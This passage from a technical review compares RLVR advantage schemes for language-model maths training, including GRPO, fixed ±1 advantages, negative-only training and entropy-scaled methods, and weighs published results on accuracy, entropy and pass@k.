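To remedy this, Nie and colleagues give each correct rollout an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, regardless of how the rest of its group scored. The advantage is 2r − 1, where r is the 0/1 score. This is the ±1 reward with no baseline, so every group now produces an update.

It isn't obvious what a model can learn from a group with no correct answer in it. Write q for the failure rate, 1 − p. Averaged over all wrong solutions, the gradient of the log-probability is ∇log q, which equals −∇p/q, because making wrong answers as a whole more likely must make right ones less likely. The advantage of −1 reverses the sign. All-wrong groups turn up with probability q^G, so their average contribution to the update is

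$$q^G \cdot \frac{\nabla p}{q} = q^{G-1}\nabla p = \frac{1}{G}\nabla\left(1-q^G\right)$$

Pass@G is 1 − q^G, so penalising all-wrong groups raises it on average if the rollouts are fresh and there is no clipping or KL penalty.

The theorem is correct but weaker than it sounds. On any one problem, pass@G rises whenever p rises, so every update along ∇p has this property, including GRPO's. ∇p also shrinks as p falls, so on a problem the model almost never solves, the useful part of the rollouts' average is tiny even though the rollouts enter the update at full weight.

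For the main experiment, Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They call the baseline DrGRPO, but it divides by the standard deviation, so it computes advantages as ordinary GRPO does. They tested the models on the full test set of 1,319 problems with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The untrained model scored 25.5%.

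| Advantage | Group size | Seeds | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 7 | 28.4% | 26.5–30.6% |
| Fixed, 2r − 1 | 4 | 7 | 73.8% | 64.6–90.1% |
| GRPO | 8 | 7 | 81.7% | 80.9–82.2% |
| Fixed, 2r − 1 | 8 | 5 | 85.8% | 82.6–93.6% |

At G = 4, the worst run with the fixed advantage beat the best GRPO run by 34 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. At G = 8, most of the difference disappeared, though every fixed-advantage run still scored higher than every GRPO run.

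The evidence for this result is weaker in other tests. The fixed advantage raised Qwen3-8B from 57.5% to 75.1% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 70.4% to 81.7%, but there were no GRPO runs for comparison. It did not improve Qwen3.5-2B. On 500 harder problems from MATH, one fixed-advantage run at G = 4 scored 36.8%, against 31.8% for GRPO. Three runs at G = 8 ranged from 21.4% to 43.4% and averaged 29.3%, against 32.3% for GRPO.

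Nie and colleagues also sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 GSM8K questions from one checkpoint per method.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81.4% | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, G = 4 or 8 not specified | 85.3% | 95.9% | 99.0% |
| Fixed advantage, G = 4 or 8 not specified | 93.2% | 98.2% | 99.4% |

The fixed advantage raised pass@1 by about 12 points and pass@100 by about 2. The researchers interpret this to mean that training mostly made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce.

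### Why the 45-point gap is hard to interpret

On average, the fixed advantage and GRPO push the model in the same direction. The expected update on each problem is 2∇p with the fixed advantage. For GRPO, Nie and colleagues calculate 1.425∇p at G = 4 and p = 0.25, and the same calculation gives between 1.40∇p and 1.50∇p at every other solve rate, so the two methods balance easy and hard problems in nearly the same way. GRPO therefore keeps at least 70% of the signal on average, although Nie and colleagues argue that a method which ignores uniform groups loses most of it. GRPO learns from fewer groups, but its updates from them are larger. When one rollout in four is right, for example, that rollout gets an advantage of 1.5, which largely makes up for the groups that contributed nothing.

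The remaining possible explanations are step size and noise. All the methods used the same learning rate, without separate tuning, and a fixed-advantage update is on average at most 1.43 times as large as GRPO's. Step size is unlikely to be the main cause, because a variant that Nie and colleagues tested scored 45.9% with an average update of 1.016∇p, which is smaller than GRPO's. That variant still gives uniform groups a small weight.

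Noise is a better candidate. The log has only four groups per step, and if 69% of groups are uniform, nearly a quarter of steps have no reward signal under GRPO. But whether a fixed advantage is less noisy depends on how the model fails. In the one-parameter model used earlier, there is only one way to be right and one way to be wrong. For a group of four on a problem with p = 0.1, the variance of the update divided by its squared mean is then 0.44 for the fixed advantage and 1.92 for GRPO, so GRPO would need over four times as many groups for the same precision. If instead every rollout in that group is different, with gradients of equal size in unrelated directions, noise depends on the average squared weight. Scaled to the same average update, this is 0.25 for the fixed advantage and 0.12 for GRPO, which makes GRPO less noisy by a factor of two.

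A fixed penalty should therefore work best when most failures share a cause that the model can fix across problems at once. Answer format is a plausible cause here. The checker looked for the answer after a "####" marker, and training cut off solutions at 256 tokens (192 in the G = 8 runs), so a correct but long solution could score as wrong.

The untrained model's scores support this too. It got 25.5% with greedy decoding but 81.4% in the pass@k test, which allowed 512 tokens. Random sampling does not normally triple a model's accuracy, and a 56-point difference is far too large to be explained by the choice of 200 questions. The older Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 70.4% untrained in the greedy test. In the pass@k test, the gap between GRPO and the fixed advantage was 8 points instead of 45.

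Much of the headline gain probably comes from the model learning to finish within the length limit and give an answer the checker can parse. GRPO's jump from 28% to 82% when the group size doubled also looks more like learning the answer format than learning arithmetic. The 8-point gap may still be a real difference in reliability, but it comes from one checkpoint per method. Nie and colleagues do not report how many failures were unreadable or truncated. Rescoring the saved outputs with a more lenient checker and a longer limit would test whether formatting and truncation explain the gains.

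### Evidence for discarding all-wrong groups

A year earlier, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the same ±1 advantage at the same group size in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* and found the opposite ranking. They trained two models on NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000 problems ranging from school exercises to olympiads, and averaged accuracy over three maths benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 53.9% with plain REINFORCE and ±1 rewards, and 56.3% with GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 24.2% and 28.4%, respectively.

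Xiong and colleagues then changed plain REINFORCE one piece at a time on the Llama model. Removing problems whose rollouts were all wrong gave the largest gain in training reward, while removing only the all-correct ones helped little. Removing both kinds gave slightly better reward and steadier entropy, and also dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it ignores all-wrong groups, whose gradients they suspect are noisy and misleading.

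Their own method, Reinforce-Rej, discards both kinds of uniform group and keeps the plain ±1 weights in the rest. It scored 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama, about the same as GRPO. By the theorem above, discarding uniform groups shortens the expected update on a problem from 2∇p to (2 − q^(G−1) − p^(G−1))∇p but does not change its direction. An improved version of RAFT, which trains only on correct rollouts, also came close to GRPO, at 56.1% and 27.6%, so the models did not need all-wrong groups to reach these scores.

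One ablation by Xiong and colleagues doesn't fit the explanation. Subtracting the group mean gives every answer an advantage of zero when a group is all right or all wrong, so it should have the same benefit as discarding those groups. But it did not improve reward, and it moved the model further from its starting point. This is possibly because discarding groups also reduces the number of rollouts over which the loss is averaged, which gives the remaining rollouts more weight. Whatever the cause, the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of discarding all-wrong groups from the effect of changing the weights on everything else.

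The two studies can be reconciled in part. Failures on competition problems, with a 4,096-token limit, are likely to be more varied than failures to state a grade-school answer in the expected layout, and GRPO does better in the noise calculation when failures are varied. Xiong and colleagues also tuned each algorithm separately and took more than one gradient step on each batch. Without a baseline, taking extra steps is riskier on problems where most of the rollouts are wrong, because the penalties then outweigh the rewards. All three differences would hurt the fixed advantage relative to GRPO or narrow an accidental lead. Neither group tested both kinds of data under one tuned recipe, which would settle the question.

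### Giving hard problems more weight

Penalising all-wrong groups both helped and hurt in experiments by Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They write the advantage as ω(p̂)(r − p̂), where r is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one, p̂ is the share of correct rollouts in the group, and ω is a weight. GRPO uses a weight of 1/√(p̂(1 − p̂)). One of their alternatives, Linear-R, uses 1/p̂, the same formula as MaxRL. When one rollout in sixteen is correct, the update multiplies the difference between the average gradients of right and wrong rollouts by 0.94 under Linear-R and by 0.24 under GRPO. When every rollout fails, Linear-R gives each one an advantage of −1. Another alternative, Plateau-R, gives −½ in that case and behaves like GRPO on problems the model solves at least half the time.

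The first test was TinyZero, which trains a model on multiplication and on puzzles that involve making a target number from a given set of numbers. A Qwen2.5-3B base model started at 2.5% accuracy and reached about 80% with Linear-R or Plateau-R, against about 74% with GRPO or RLOO. All the methods had similar accuracy until roughly step 150 to 200, after which only the runs that favoured hard problems kept improving. Three separate runs of Linear-R gave similar curves. Setting the advantage to zero in all-wrong groups made Plateau-R less stable and less accurate. A smaller learning rate fixed the instability but not the loss of accuracy, though this version still beat GRPO.

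On GSM8K, Heckel and colleagues had to do the reverse and ignore all-wrong groups for the first 50 or 100 steps, depending on batch size. The Llama-3.1-8B base model solved only 1.3% of problems at first, and these groups dominated the gradient. Plateau-R then finished slightly ahead of GRPO. All-wrong groups seem to be most harmful when there are too few successes to balance them, which fits Xiong and colleagues' account better than Nie and colleagues'.

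The gains did not extend to models that had already learned to reason from worked examples. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 38% to 53–56% on MATH with every weighting, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 showed no benefit on DAPO's dataset.

Heckel and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for favouring hard problems early on. In an idealised model that treats each problem separately, with unlimited rollouts, the solve rate ρ changes over time as

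$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \frac{1}{\beta}\rho(1-\rho)\,\omega(\rho)$$

where β limits how far each update can move the policy. If every weighting has the same total budget, meaning the same area under ω between the starting and target solve rates, GRPO's reaches the target in the least time. But a model that rarely succeeds needs about 1/ρ rollouts to see one success. Charging for those rollouts changes the best weight to 1/(ρ√(1 − ρ)), which is close to Linear-R when ρ is small. Real problems share one network, so the model can't predict the size of the gain.

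### Dynamic sampling and larger groups

*DAPO* uses dynamic sampling, in which the trainer keeps generating groups of answers, discards those that are all right or all wrong, and updates the model only when it has a full batch of mixed groups. This was the last change the team added, and it raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of any step. The team argues that the extra sampling need not slow training much, because a few very long rollouts usually determine how long generation takes. Their run with dynamic sampling also reached the same performance sooner than the one without it.

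That comparison does not hold the number of rollouts fixed. Le and colleagues tested dynamic sampling with and without that number fixed, alongside their own method, RL-ZVP. The table shows their accuracy figures averaged over six maths benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1% | 49.9% |
| Dynamic sampling, same number of rollouts | 30.6% | 35.1% |
| Dynamic sampling, same number of gradient steps | 32.9% | 49.6% |
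| RL-ZVP | 33.9% | 55.1% |

Dynamic sampling needed roughly three to five times as many rollouts as GRPO to make the same number of gradient steps, and even then it brought no gain on the larger model. With equal rollouts, it makes far fewer updates, which probably explains its poor score in that comparison. These runs used smaller models than DAPO's 32-billion-parameter one, so they don't refute DAPO's 8-point gain, but they show that the benefit depends on whether the methods are compared at equal rollouts or equal gradient steps.

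Larger groups address the same problem by making a mix of right and wrong answers more likely. Nie and colleagues' GRPO runs gained 53 points from doubling G, though that figure has the same answer-format problem as the rest of their results. The Falcon-H1R team gained little from going beyond 16 rollouts, and the formula shows why returns diminish. Going from 8 to 16 rollouts doubles the compute needed for generation. This more than halves the share of uniform groups at a solve rate of 0.1, but only lowers it from 92% to 85% at a solve rate of 0.01.

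Choosing problems more carefully takes less compute. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes a trainer that saves problems with informative solve rates and reuses them later with fresh rollouts. This greatly reduced the number of uniform groups and sped up early learning, but accuracy eventually levelled off at the same level as the baseline's. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls how random the rollouts are, for problems that have stopped producing mixed groups. It reports better average and majority-vote accuracy on several maths benchmarks.

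### Entropy-scaled advantages

RL-ZVP leaves mixed groups to GRPO and gives the tokens in uniform groups an advantage of their own. Let H be the model's entropy at a token, H_max the highest entropy in that rollout, and α a small scaling factor:

$$A = \begin{cases} \alpha H & \text{if every rollout is right} \\ -\alpha\,(H_{\max} - H) & \text{if every rollout is wrong} \end{cases}$$

When every sampled answer is correct, the largest rewards go to tokens where the model was uncertain, often connecting words where the solution could have gone another way. When every answer is wrong, the penalty falls mainly on tokens where the model was confident. The uncertain tokens are penalized least, so the model can still try different routes from those points.

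In Le and colleagues' table, RL-ZVP outperforms GRPO by 2.8 points on the smaller model and 5.2 on the larger, with no additional rollouts. For the larger model, the gains range from about 1 point on the Minerva benchmark to 8.6 on OlympiadBench. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an outside test in which RL-ZVP was added to a GRPO pipeline that also replays problems. Compared with the untrained models, average scores on text benchmarks rose from 25.2 to 29.0 for a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters and from 45.3 to 47.5 for one with 2 billion. Those gains include whatever GRPO and replay contributed. The paper's own method, which puts help from a stronger model into the prompt, scored higher.

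In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to whole answers. Their method, LENS, penalises wrong rollouts more when the model was more confident in them. Unlike a uniform −1, this gives the rollouts in an all-wrong group different scores, so GRPO can learn which ones to move away from most. They derive the penalty from maximum-likelihood training of a reward model and report better efficiency and performance than GRPO. The penalty still can't identify a correct answer that none of the rollouts contains.

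## What rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones each do to a model

The ±1 reward makes a model more likely to repeat solutions that the checker accepted and less likely to repeat those it rejected. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) separated these effects by training one copy of a model only on correct rollouts, called positive sample reinforcement (PSR), and another only on wrong ones, called negative sample reinforcement (NSR). The NSR copy became about as accurate as one trained on both, and it kept a wider range of solutions.

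As the earlier algebra implies, both halves of the reward have the same expected gradient, ∇p, when the rollouts are sampled from the current model. Any difference between the trained models must therefore come from what this average leaves out, such as random sampling, clipping, and taking several gradient steps on each batch.

Random sampling alone can make positive-only and negative-only training produce different results. Suppose a model always solves a problem and splits its rollouts evenly between two valid methods. Negative-only training has no wrong rollouts to penalise, so it doesn't change the model. Positive-only training rewards whichever method is sampled, which makes that method slightly more likely to be sampled again. These updates average out to zero, but they still move the model at random, and they shrink as one method takes over. The model therefore spends most of its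 time using one method almost exclusively.

### One update on three tokens

At each position, the network gives every token v a raw score, or logit, z_v, and converts these scores into probabilities π_v. Suppose the model samples token y in a rollout with reward R, which is +1 or −1. One gradient step of size η then changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_v = \begin{cases} \eta R\,(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v = y \\ -\eta R\,\pi_v & \text{for every other token} \end{cases}$$

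Rewarding a correct answer raises the logit of each sampled token and lowers the logits of all the others, while penalising a wrong answer does the reverse. Zhu and colleagues give both gradients with an extra factor of π_y, the sampled token's probability, because they differentiate the probability instead of its logarithm. The loss they trained with uses a probability ratio, and its gradient for the first step on fresh rollouts doesn't have this extra factor.

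Suppose the next token can only be "add", "subtract" or "divide", with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The table shows the effect of one step with η = 1, which is far larger than a real step.

| Update | "add" | "subtract" | "divide" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.90 |
| Reward "add" | 74.1% | 18.4% | 7.5% | 0.73 |
| Penalise "add" | 43.8% | 44.1% | 12.0% | 0.98 |
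| Reward "divide" | 41.3% | 27.9% | 30.8% | 1.08 |
| Penalise "divide" | 71.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.69 |

When the trainer penalises "add", "subtract" gains about seven times as much probability as "divide", although it was only three times as likely to begin with. The penalty raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the likelier tokens gain a disproportionate share of the probability. This moves the model towards the most likely alternative. If the right token was unlikely, the penalty raises its probability only slightly and may even lower it, as when penalising "divide" also makes "subtract" less likely.

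The factor 1 − π_y keeps the update small for tokens to which the model assigns a probability near 1. This matters because a wrong solution contains plenty of correct grammar and routine algebra, all of which gets the same −1 as the mistake. A single penalty lowers the logit of a token with a probability of 99% by only 0.01η.

### Training on only one half

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight rollouts per problem. They then sampled 256 solutions to each test problem and computed pass@k for k from 1 to 256. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256.

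| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Positive-only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Negative-only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |

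A model that never received a reward for a correct solution gained 12.5 points in pass@1 on MATH, nearly as much as a model trained with GRPO. Such a gain is expected given the shared gradient.

Positive-only training also raised pass@1, but the model gained much less from extra attempts. On MATH, it was already behind the base model at pass@4, and by pass@256 the gap was 5.7 points. According to the abstract, negative-only training improves on the base model at every k, but on MATH it only ties at k = 128 and 256. Its AIME lead at k = 256 is also weak evidence, because the difference between 53.3% and 46.7% is only two of the competition's 30 problems. There is firmer evidence that negative-only training avoided the loss that positive-only training caused.

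Entropy on the test problems followed the same pattern, dropping quickly under positive-only training and staying near the untrained model's level under negative-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between. The negative-only model also got all eight rollouts right on fewer training problems.

The other model, Qwen3-4B, has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length, and a non-thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in non-thinking mode, knowing that it could do much better in thinking mode, where it scored 94.5% at pass@1 on MATH before this training. In non-thinking mode, negative-only training raised the score to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%. Positive-only training brought no improvement and considerably lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. Zhu and colleagues measured this model only up to pass@64.

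Their explanation is that positive-only training reinforces whatever the model currently does most often, which here is giving short answers in the non-thinking style. Penalties push it away from that style when it fails, and towards the longer one. This fits the token arithmetic, but it also means the experiment suits negative-only training unusually well, because the model already had a better style to switch to.

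Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of gradient steps of negative-only training. Giving correct rollouts a small weight in training prevented the decline.

### Less favourable results on three models

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained for 300 steps on DAPO's integer-answer dataset, and used DAPO itself as the method that learns from both correct and wrong answers. The results depended heavily on the starting model.

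Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained only with rewards for correct answers or only with penalties for wrong ones, but it improved more with both. Tang and colleagues found that the penalty-only version only matched DAPO at pass@32, and they conclude that the earlier claim about wider coverage holds only for certain models. The two studies disagree less than this conclusion suggests, because Zhu and colleagues' penalty-only model led GRPO by just 1.8 points at pass@32 on both MATH and AIME 2025. Most of its advantage on AIME came at larger k.

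The second model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned long reasoning from R1's solutions. It improved steadily only when trained on both halves, and training on either half alone made it progressively worse. Positive-only training shortened its responses, while negative-only training lengthened them. The negative-only version had a lower training reward than the positive-only one but did better on the validation problems.

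Qwen3-8B-Base failed in different ways when trained only on rewards for correct answers and only on penalties for wrong ones. With positive-only training, its reward fell sharply and then recovered, because the model had stopped reasoning and begun to state answers directly. A guess that happens to match an integer answer receives the full reward, and a wrong guess receives no penalty. With negative-only training, the reward fluctuated without rising, and some outputs ended in garbled characters. Each penalty moves probability from the tokens the model used to other tokens, and without a reward for correct text, nothing corrects the model once that probability reaches nonsense.

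Old rollouts may have made this worse, since Tang and colleagues took sixteen gradient steps on each batch, while Zhu and colleagues took four. On the 0/1 scale, negative-only training is REINFORCE with a baseline of 1, because right answers get a weight of 0 and wrong ones get −1. The mean reward can't exceed 1, and Arnal and colleagues' theorem predicts collapse when the baseline is at or above the mean reward and the rollouts come from an older policy. Tang and colleagues also found that training on wrong rollouts widened the gap between the probabilities that the rollout software and the training software assign to the same tokens. This gap makes even new rollouts slightly off-policy. No one has rerun the Qwen3-8B-Base experiment with a single step per batch, so it is unclear how much the model and the recipe each contributed.

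Tang and colleagues counted short sequences of consecutive tokens to test whether rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones teach a model different things. Positive-only training gave the highest share of sequences that had appeared in earlier correct rollouts, a measure they call sharpening. Negative-only training gave the highest share of sequences that had never appeared before, which they call discovery. The name "discovery" overstates what this measure shows, because garbled text is also full of new sequences.

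### Why penalising a likely token and an unlikely one have opposite effects

In the three-token example, penalising "add", the most likely token, raised entropy from 0.90 to 0.98, because probability taken from the most likely token spreads among the alternatives. Penalising "divide" lowered entropy to 0.69, because most of the probability taken from an unlikely token goes to the most likely one.

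Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, turn this into a general rule. If the sampled token has probability π and the entropy at that position is H, a reward changes the entropy approximately in proportion to

$$\delta = -\pi(1-\pi)(\log \pi + H)$$

and a penalty changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. The sign of δ flips at π = e^(−H), which is 41% in the example. Whether a token counts as likely therefore depends on how undecided the model is at that point. The rule gives four cases, or quadrants, shown here with the figures from the example.

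| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct rollout | Entropy falls (0.90 to 0.73) | Entropy rises (0.90 to 1.08) |
| In a wrong rollout | Entropy rises (0.90 to 0.98) | Entropy falls (0.90 to 0.69) |

The formula is only approximate, because it includes the change in the sampled token's own logit but leaves out changes in the other tokens' logits. In tests on three Qwen models, it was better at ordering the entropy changes than at predicting their size. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.72 with the real changes, but an ordinary correlation of only about 0.4.

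When Tang and colleagues changed the weight on the most and least probable fifth of tokens, separately for correct and wrong rollouts, entropy moved in the predicted direction in all four quadrants. The rule also explains DAPO's higher clipping limit. The upper limit mostly cuts off unlikely tokens in correct rollouts, which raise entropy, so a higher limit keeps more of them in the update. Hao and colleagues confirmed that a looser upper limit slows the fall in entropy and that a looser lower limit speeds it up.

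They also found that positive-only training collapsed entropy quickly, while negative-only training kept it high. They argue that most sampled tokens are likely ones, so rewards mostly lower entropy and penalties mostly raise it. This explanation is incomplete because unlikely tokens, though sampled less often, have larger effects. If every sampled token received the same penalty, the rises and falls in entropy would cancel exactly on average. Taking several training steps on the same rollouts breaks this balance. Repeated rewards eventually concentrate probability on the sampled token, however unlikely it was at first, whereas repeated penalties can only eliminate that token and move its probability to the others.

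### Does training only sharpen what the base model can do?

These results bear on a dispute over whether RLVR teaches a model anything new or only concentrates probability on solutions the model could already produce, which is called sharpening. The dispute became prominent with Yue and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Yang (2026) recounts in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that the main evidence is a pair of pass@k curves. The trained model starts ahead at k = 1, but the base model overtakes it by k = 256, which suggests that training has lost some solutions and added none.

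In Zhu and colleagues' results, the drop in pass@k at large k comes mainly from rewarding correct answers. That would make the drop a side effect of how RLVR weights rollouts, rather than a limit on what a model can learn from a right-or-wrong reward.

Yang questions whether most of the published crossings are real. The estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same solutions, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. His test requires the trained model to be reliably ahead at some k and reliably behind at a larger one, judged by confidence bands that cover the whole curve. He applied it to nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as primary evidence, on 1,000 problems with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per solution. One model narrowly passed, and none did after he corrected for multiple tests.

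Token limits complicate the comparison further, because untrained models write longer solutions and run out of space more often. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B, another publicly released reasoning model, failed to finish 12% of its solutions, while its base model failed to finish 31%. The two models' curves did not cross at that limit. They visibly crossed at 16,000 tokens, but the crossing was statistically supported only at 32,000.

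Even with better measurement, some trained models still fall behind their base model as the number of attempts grows. On 1,060 competition problems that Yang had checked for overlap with the training data, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 attempts. One was ProRL, whose developers had argued that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. For two 7-billion-parameter models, the results did not support a loss. Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO in four variants and measured up to 4,096 attempts on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind.

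An analysis of individual problems found that ProRL training improved average performance on hard problems. This contradicts the simple version of sharpening, in which training helps on easier problems and hurts on harder ones. The effect varied even between problems that the base model found equally hard. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, and after training it solved one of them 105 times and the other not once. Training lowered pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) at large k because the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer on 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve.

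When every rollout on a problem is wrong, every advantage is zero, so GRPO can't correct the model. A fixed reward of −1 would still penalise a wrong answer that the model is likely to give, which makes other answers more likely. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, so every reward was a penalty. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. When they trained on problems with more successes instead, pass@256 fell, and it fell further the more often the model had succeeded.

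They explain this by saying that extra successes add little once a model can sometimes solve a problem. A problem with a true solve rate of 1/8 already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1, so further training on it can't raise that score but can still reduce the variety of the model's outputs. In their standard run, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They do overstate what one success shows, since a model will also occasionally solve a problem with a solve rate of 0.001, where pass@256 is only 23%.

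Chen and colleagues also report that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. This is weaker evidence for new abilities than it sounds, because a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row. Sampling the base model again would therefore also solve some of these problems. No finite number of failed attempts can rule out that the model solves a problem very rarely.

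### Why gains on some problems cost others

If each problem had its own policy, exact gradient training could never lower its solve rate. Drops in solve rate must therefore come from problems sharing a policy. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes them to interference, in which learning to solve some problems makes correct solutions to others less likely.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) works this out for a model that chooses among fixed strategies shared across problems. For illustration, suppose algebra is the only way to solve 80% of the problems and geometry the only way to solve the rest. A model that picks algebra 60% of the time has a pass@1 of 56% and a pass@256 of almost 100%. If training raises the algebra share to 99.9%, pass@1 climbs to 80%. But the model now tries geometry only once in a thousand attempts, so pass@256 drops to about 85%.

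Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 makes at least one problem harder for the model. For the trained model's pass@k to fall below the original model's at large k, the hardest problems must also be solvable only by below-average strategies. He concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of solvable problems, but he assumes much of this by fixing the list of strategies in advance. He trains no language models, so the paper explains how a trade-off can arise but not how often real training meets these conditions.

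Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *The Choice of Divergence* that models trained in the usual ways still solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training. The standard KL penalty did not prevent this because it penalises a model for producing solutions to which the reference copy gives low probability, but hardly penalises it for dropping solutions that the reference copy would produce. Reversing the direction of the penalty, so that it heavily penalises dropping those solutions, improved both pass@1 and pass@k over GRPO.

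### Evidence from outside the Qwen family

The comparisons by Zhu and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues use only Qwen models and models derived from them. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) cites results suggesting that RLVR works less well on Llama models than on Qwen. Negative-only training is especially likely to depend on the starting model, because penalties shift probability to outputs that the model was already likely to produce.

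The four entropy effects should also appear in models other than Qwen, because the token-level arithmetic applies to any model that turns logits into probabilities in the standard way. Hao and colleagues tested their entropy-control method on Llama and Mistral models, but they didn't test positive-only or negative-only training there. Xiong and colleagues' improved RAFT, a positive-only method, came within a point of GRPO's average accuracy on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This supports the claim that positive-only training raises pass@1, but doesn't show whether it reduces variety. The claim that negative-only training preserves pass@256 has no comparable support outside Qwen.

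The evidence that ordinary RLVR narrows a model is mixed. Li and colleagues, whose experiments included Llama models, describe falling pass@k as a general problem. But after Yang corrected for multiple tests, none of the nine models he tested, including the Llama-3.1-8B version of SimpleRL-Zoo, had a statistically supported crossing in its pass@k curves. This doesn't prove that the Llama model's curves never cross, because 1,000 problems may be too few to detect a small loss.

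A small study of another model family found the opposite of narrowing. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model, through 13 checkpoints of RLVR on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They interpret this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The 94.5% does show that the model could reach most of the answers before RLVR, but the rise to 96.9% isn't evidence for sharpening, since pure sharpening predicts no gain at large k. It isn't strong evidence for new abilities either, because the study covered only one small model and grade-school problems.

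## Giving rewards and penalties unequal weight

A trainer can use both rewards and penalties but give one more weight. Some trainers raise the penalty to discourage guessing, but the studies here do so mainly to keep solutions varied. Most multiply one of an existing rule's weights by a constant, either the weight on correct rollouts, w₊, or the weight on wrong ones, w₋. In this section, λ is the factor by which this changes the ratio w₊/w₋. A λ of 1 leaves the rule unchanged, 0 gives negative-only training, and values above 1 shift weight towards rewards.

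With fresh rollouts, the expected update on any one problem is (w₊ + w₋)∇p, so λ cannot change its direction. λ can still change the noise in the update, the effect of old rollouts, and how much each problem counts.

The same λ also has different effects under different rules. GRPO gives the correct and wrong rollouts in a group equal total weight, so λ = 0.1 makes the total reward a tenth of the total penalty on every problem. Without a baseline, this ratio also depends on how many rollouts are correct.

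| Rule | Total reward ÷ total penalty at p = 0.25 | At p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 reward, no baseline | 0.33 | 3 |
| ±1 reward, no baseline, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| GRPO | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GRPO, λ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

### Cutting the reward to a tenth

After testing positive-only and negative-only training, Zhu and colleagues tried Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives a correct rollout a reward of +0.1 and a wrong one −1, with no baseline. Trained this way on MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached a pass@1 of 76.6%, level with PPO and slightly above GRPO and negative-only training. Its pass@256 of 96.7% was above GRPO's and nearly matched the untrained model's. On AIME 2025, Weighted-REINFORCE had the highest pass@256 of any method, at 56.7%, but this was 17 of 30 problems, only one more than negative-only training and two more than GRPO.

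The main comparison has no run with λ = 1, the ordinary ±1 reward without a baseline, so it can't separate the effect of shrinking the reward from the effect of using REINFORCE instead of GRPO or PPO.

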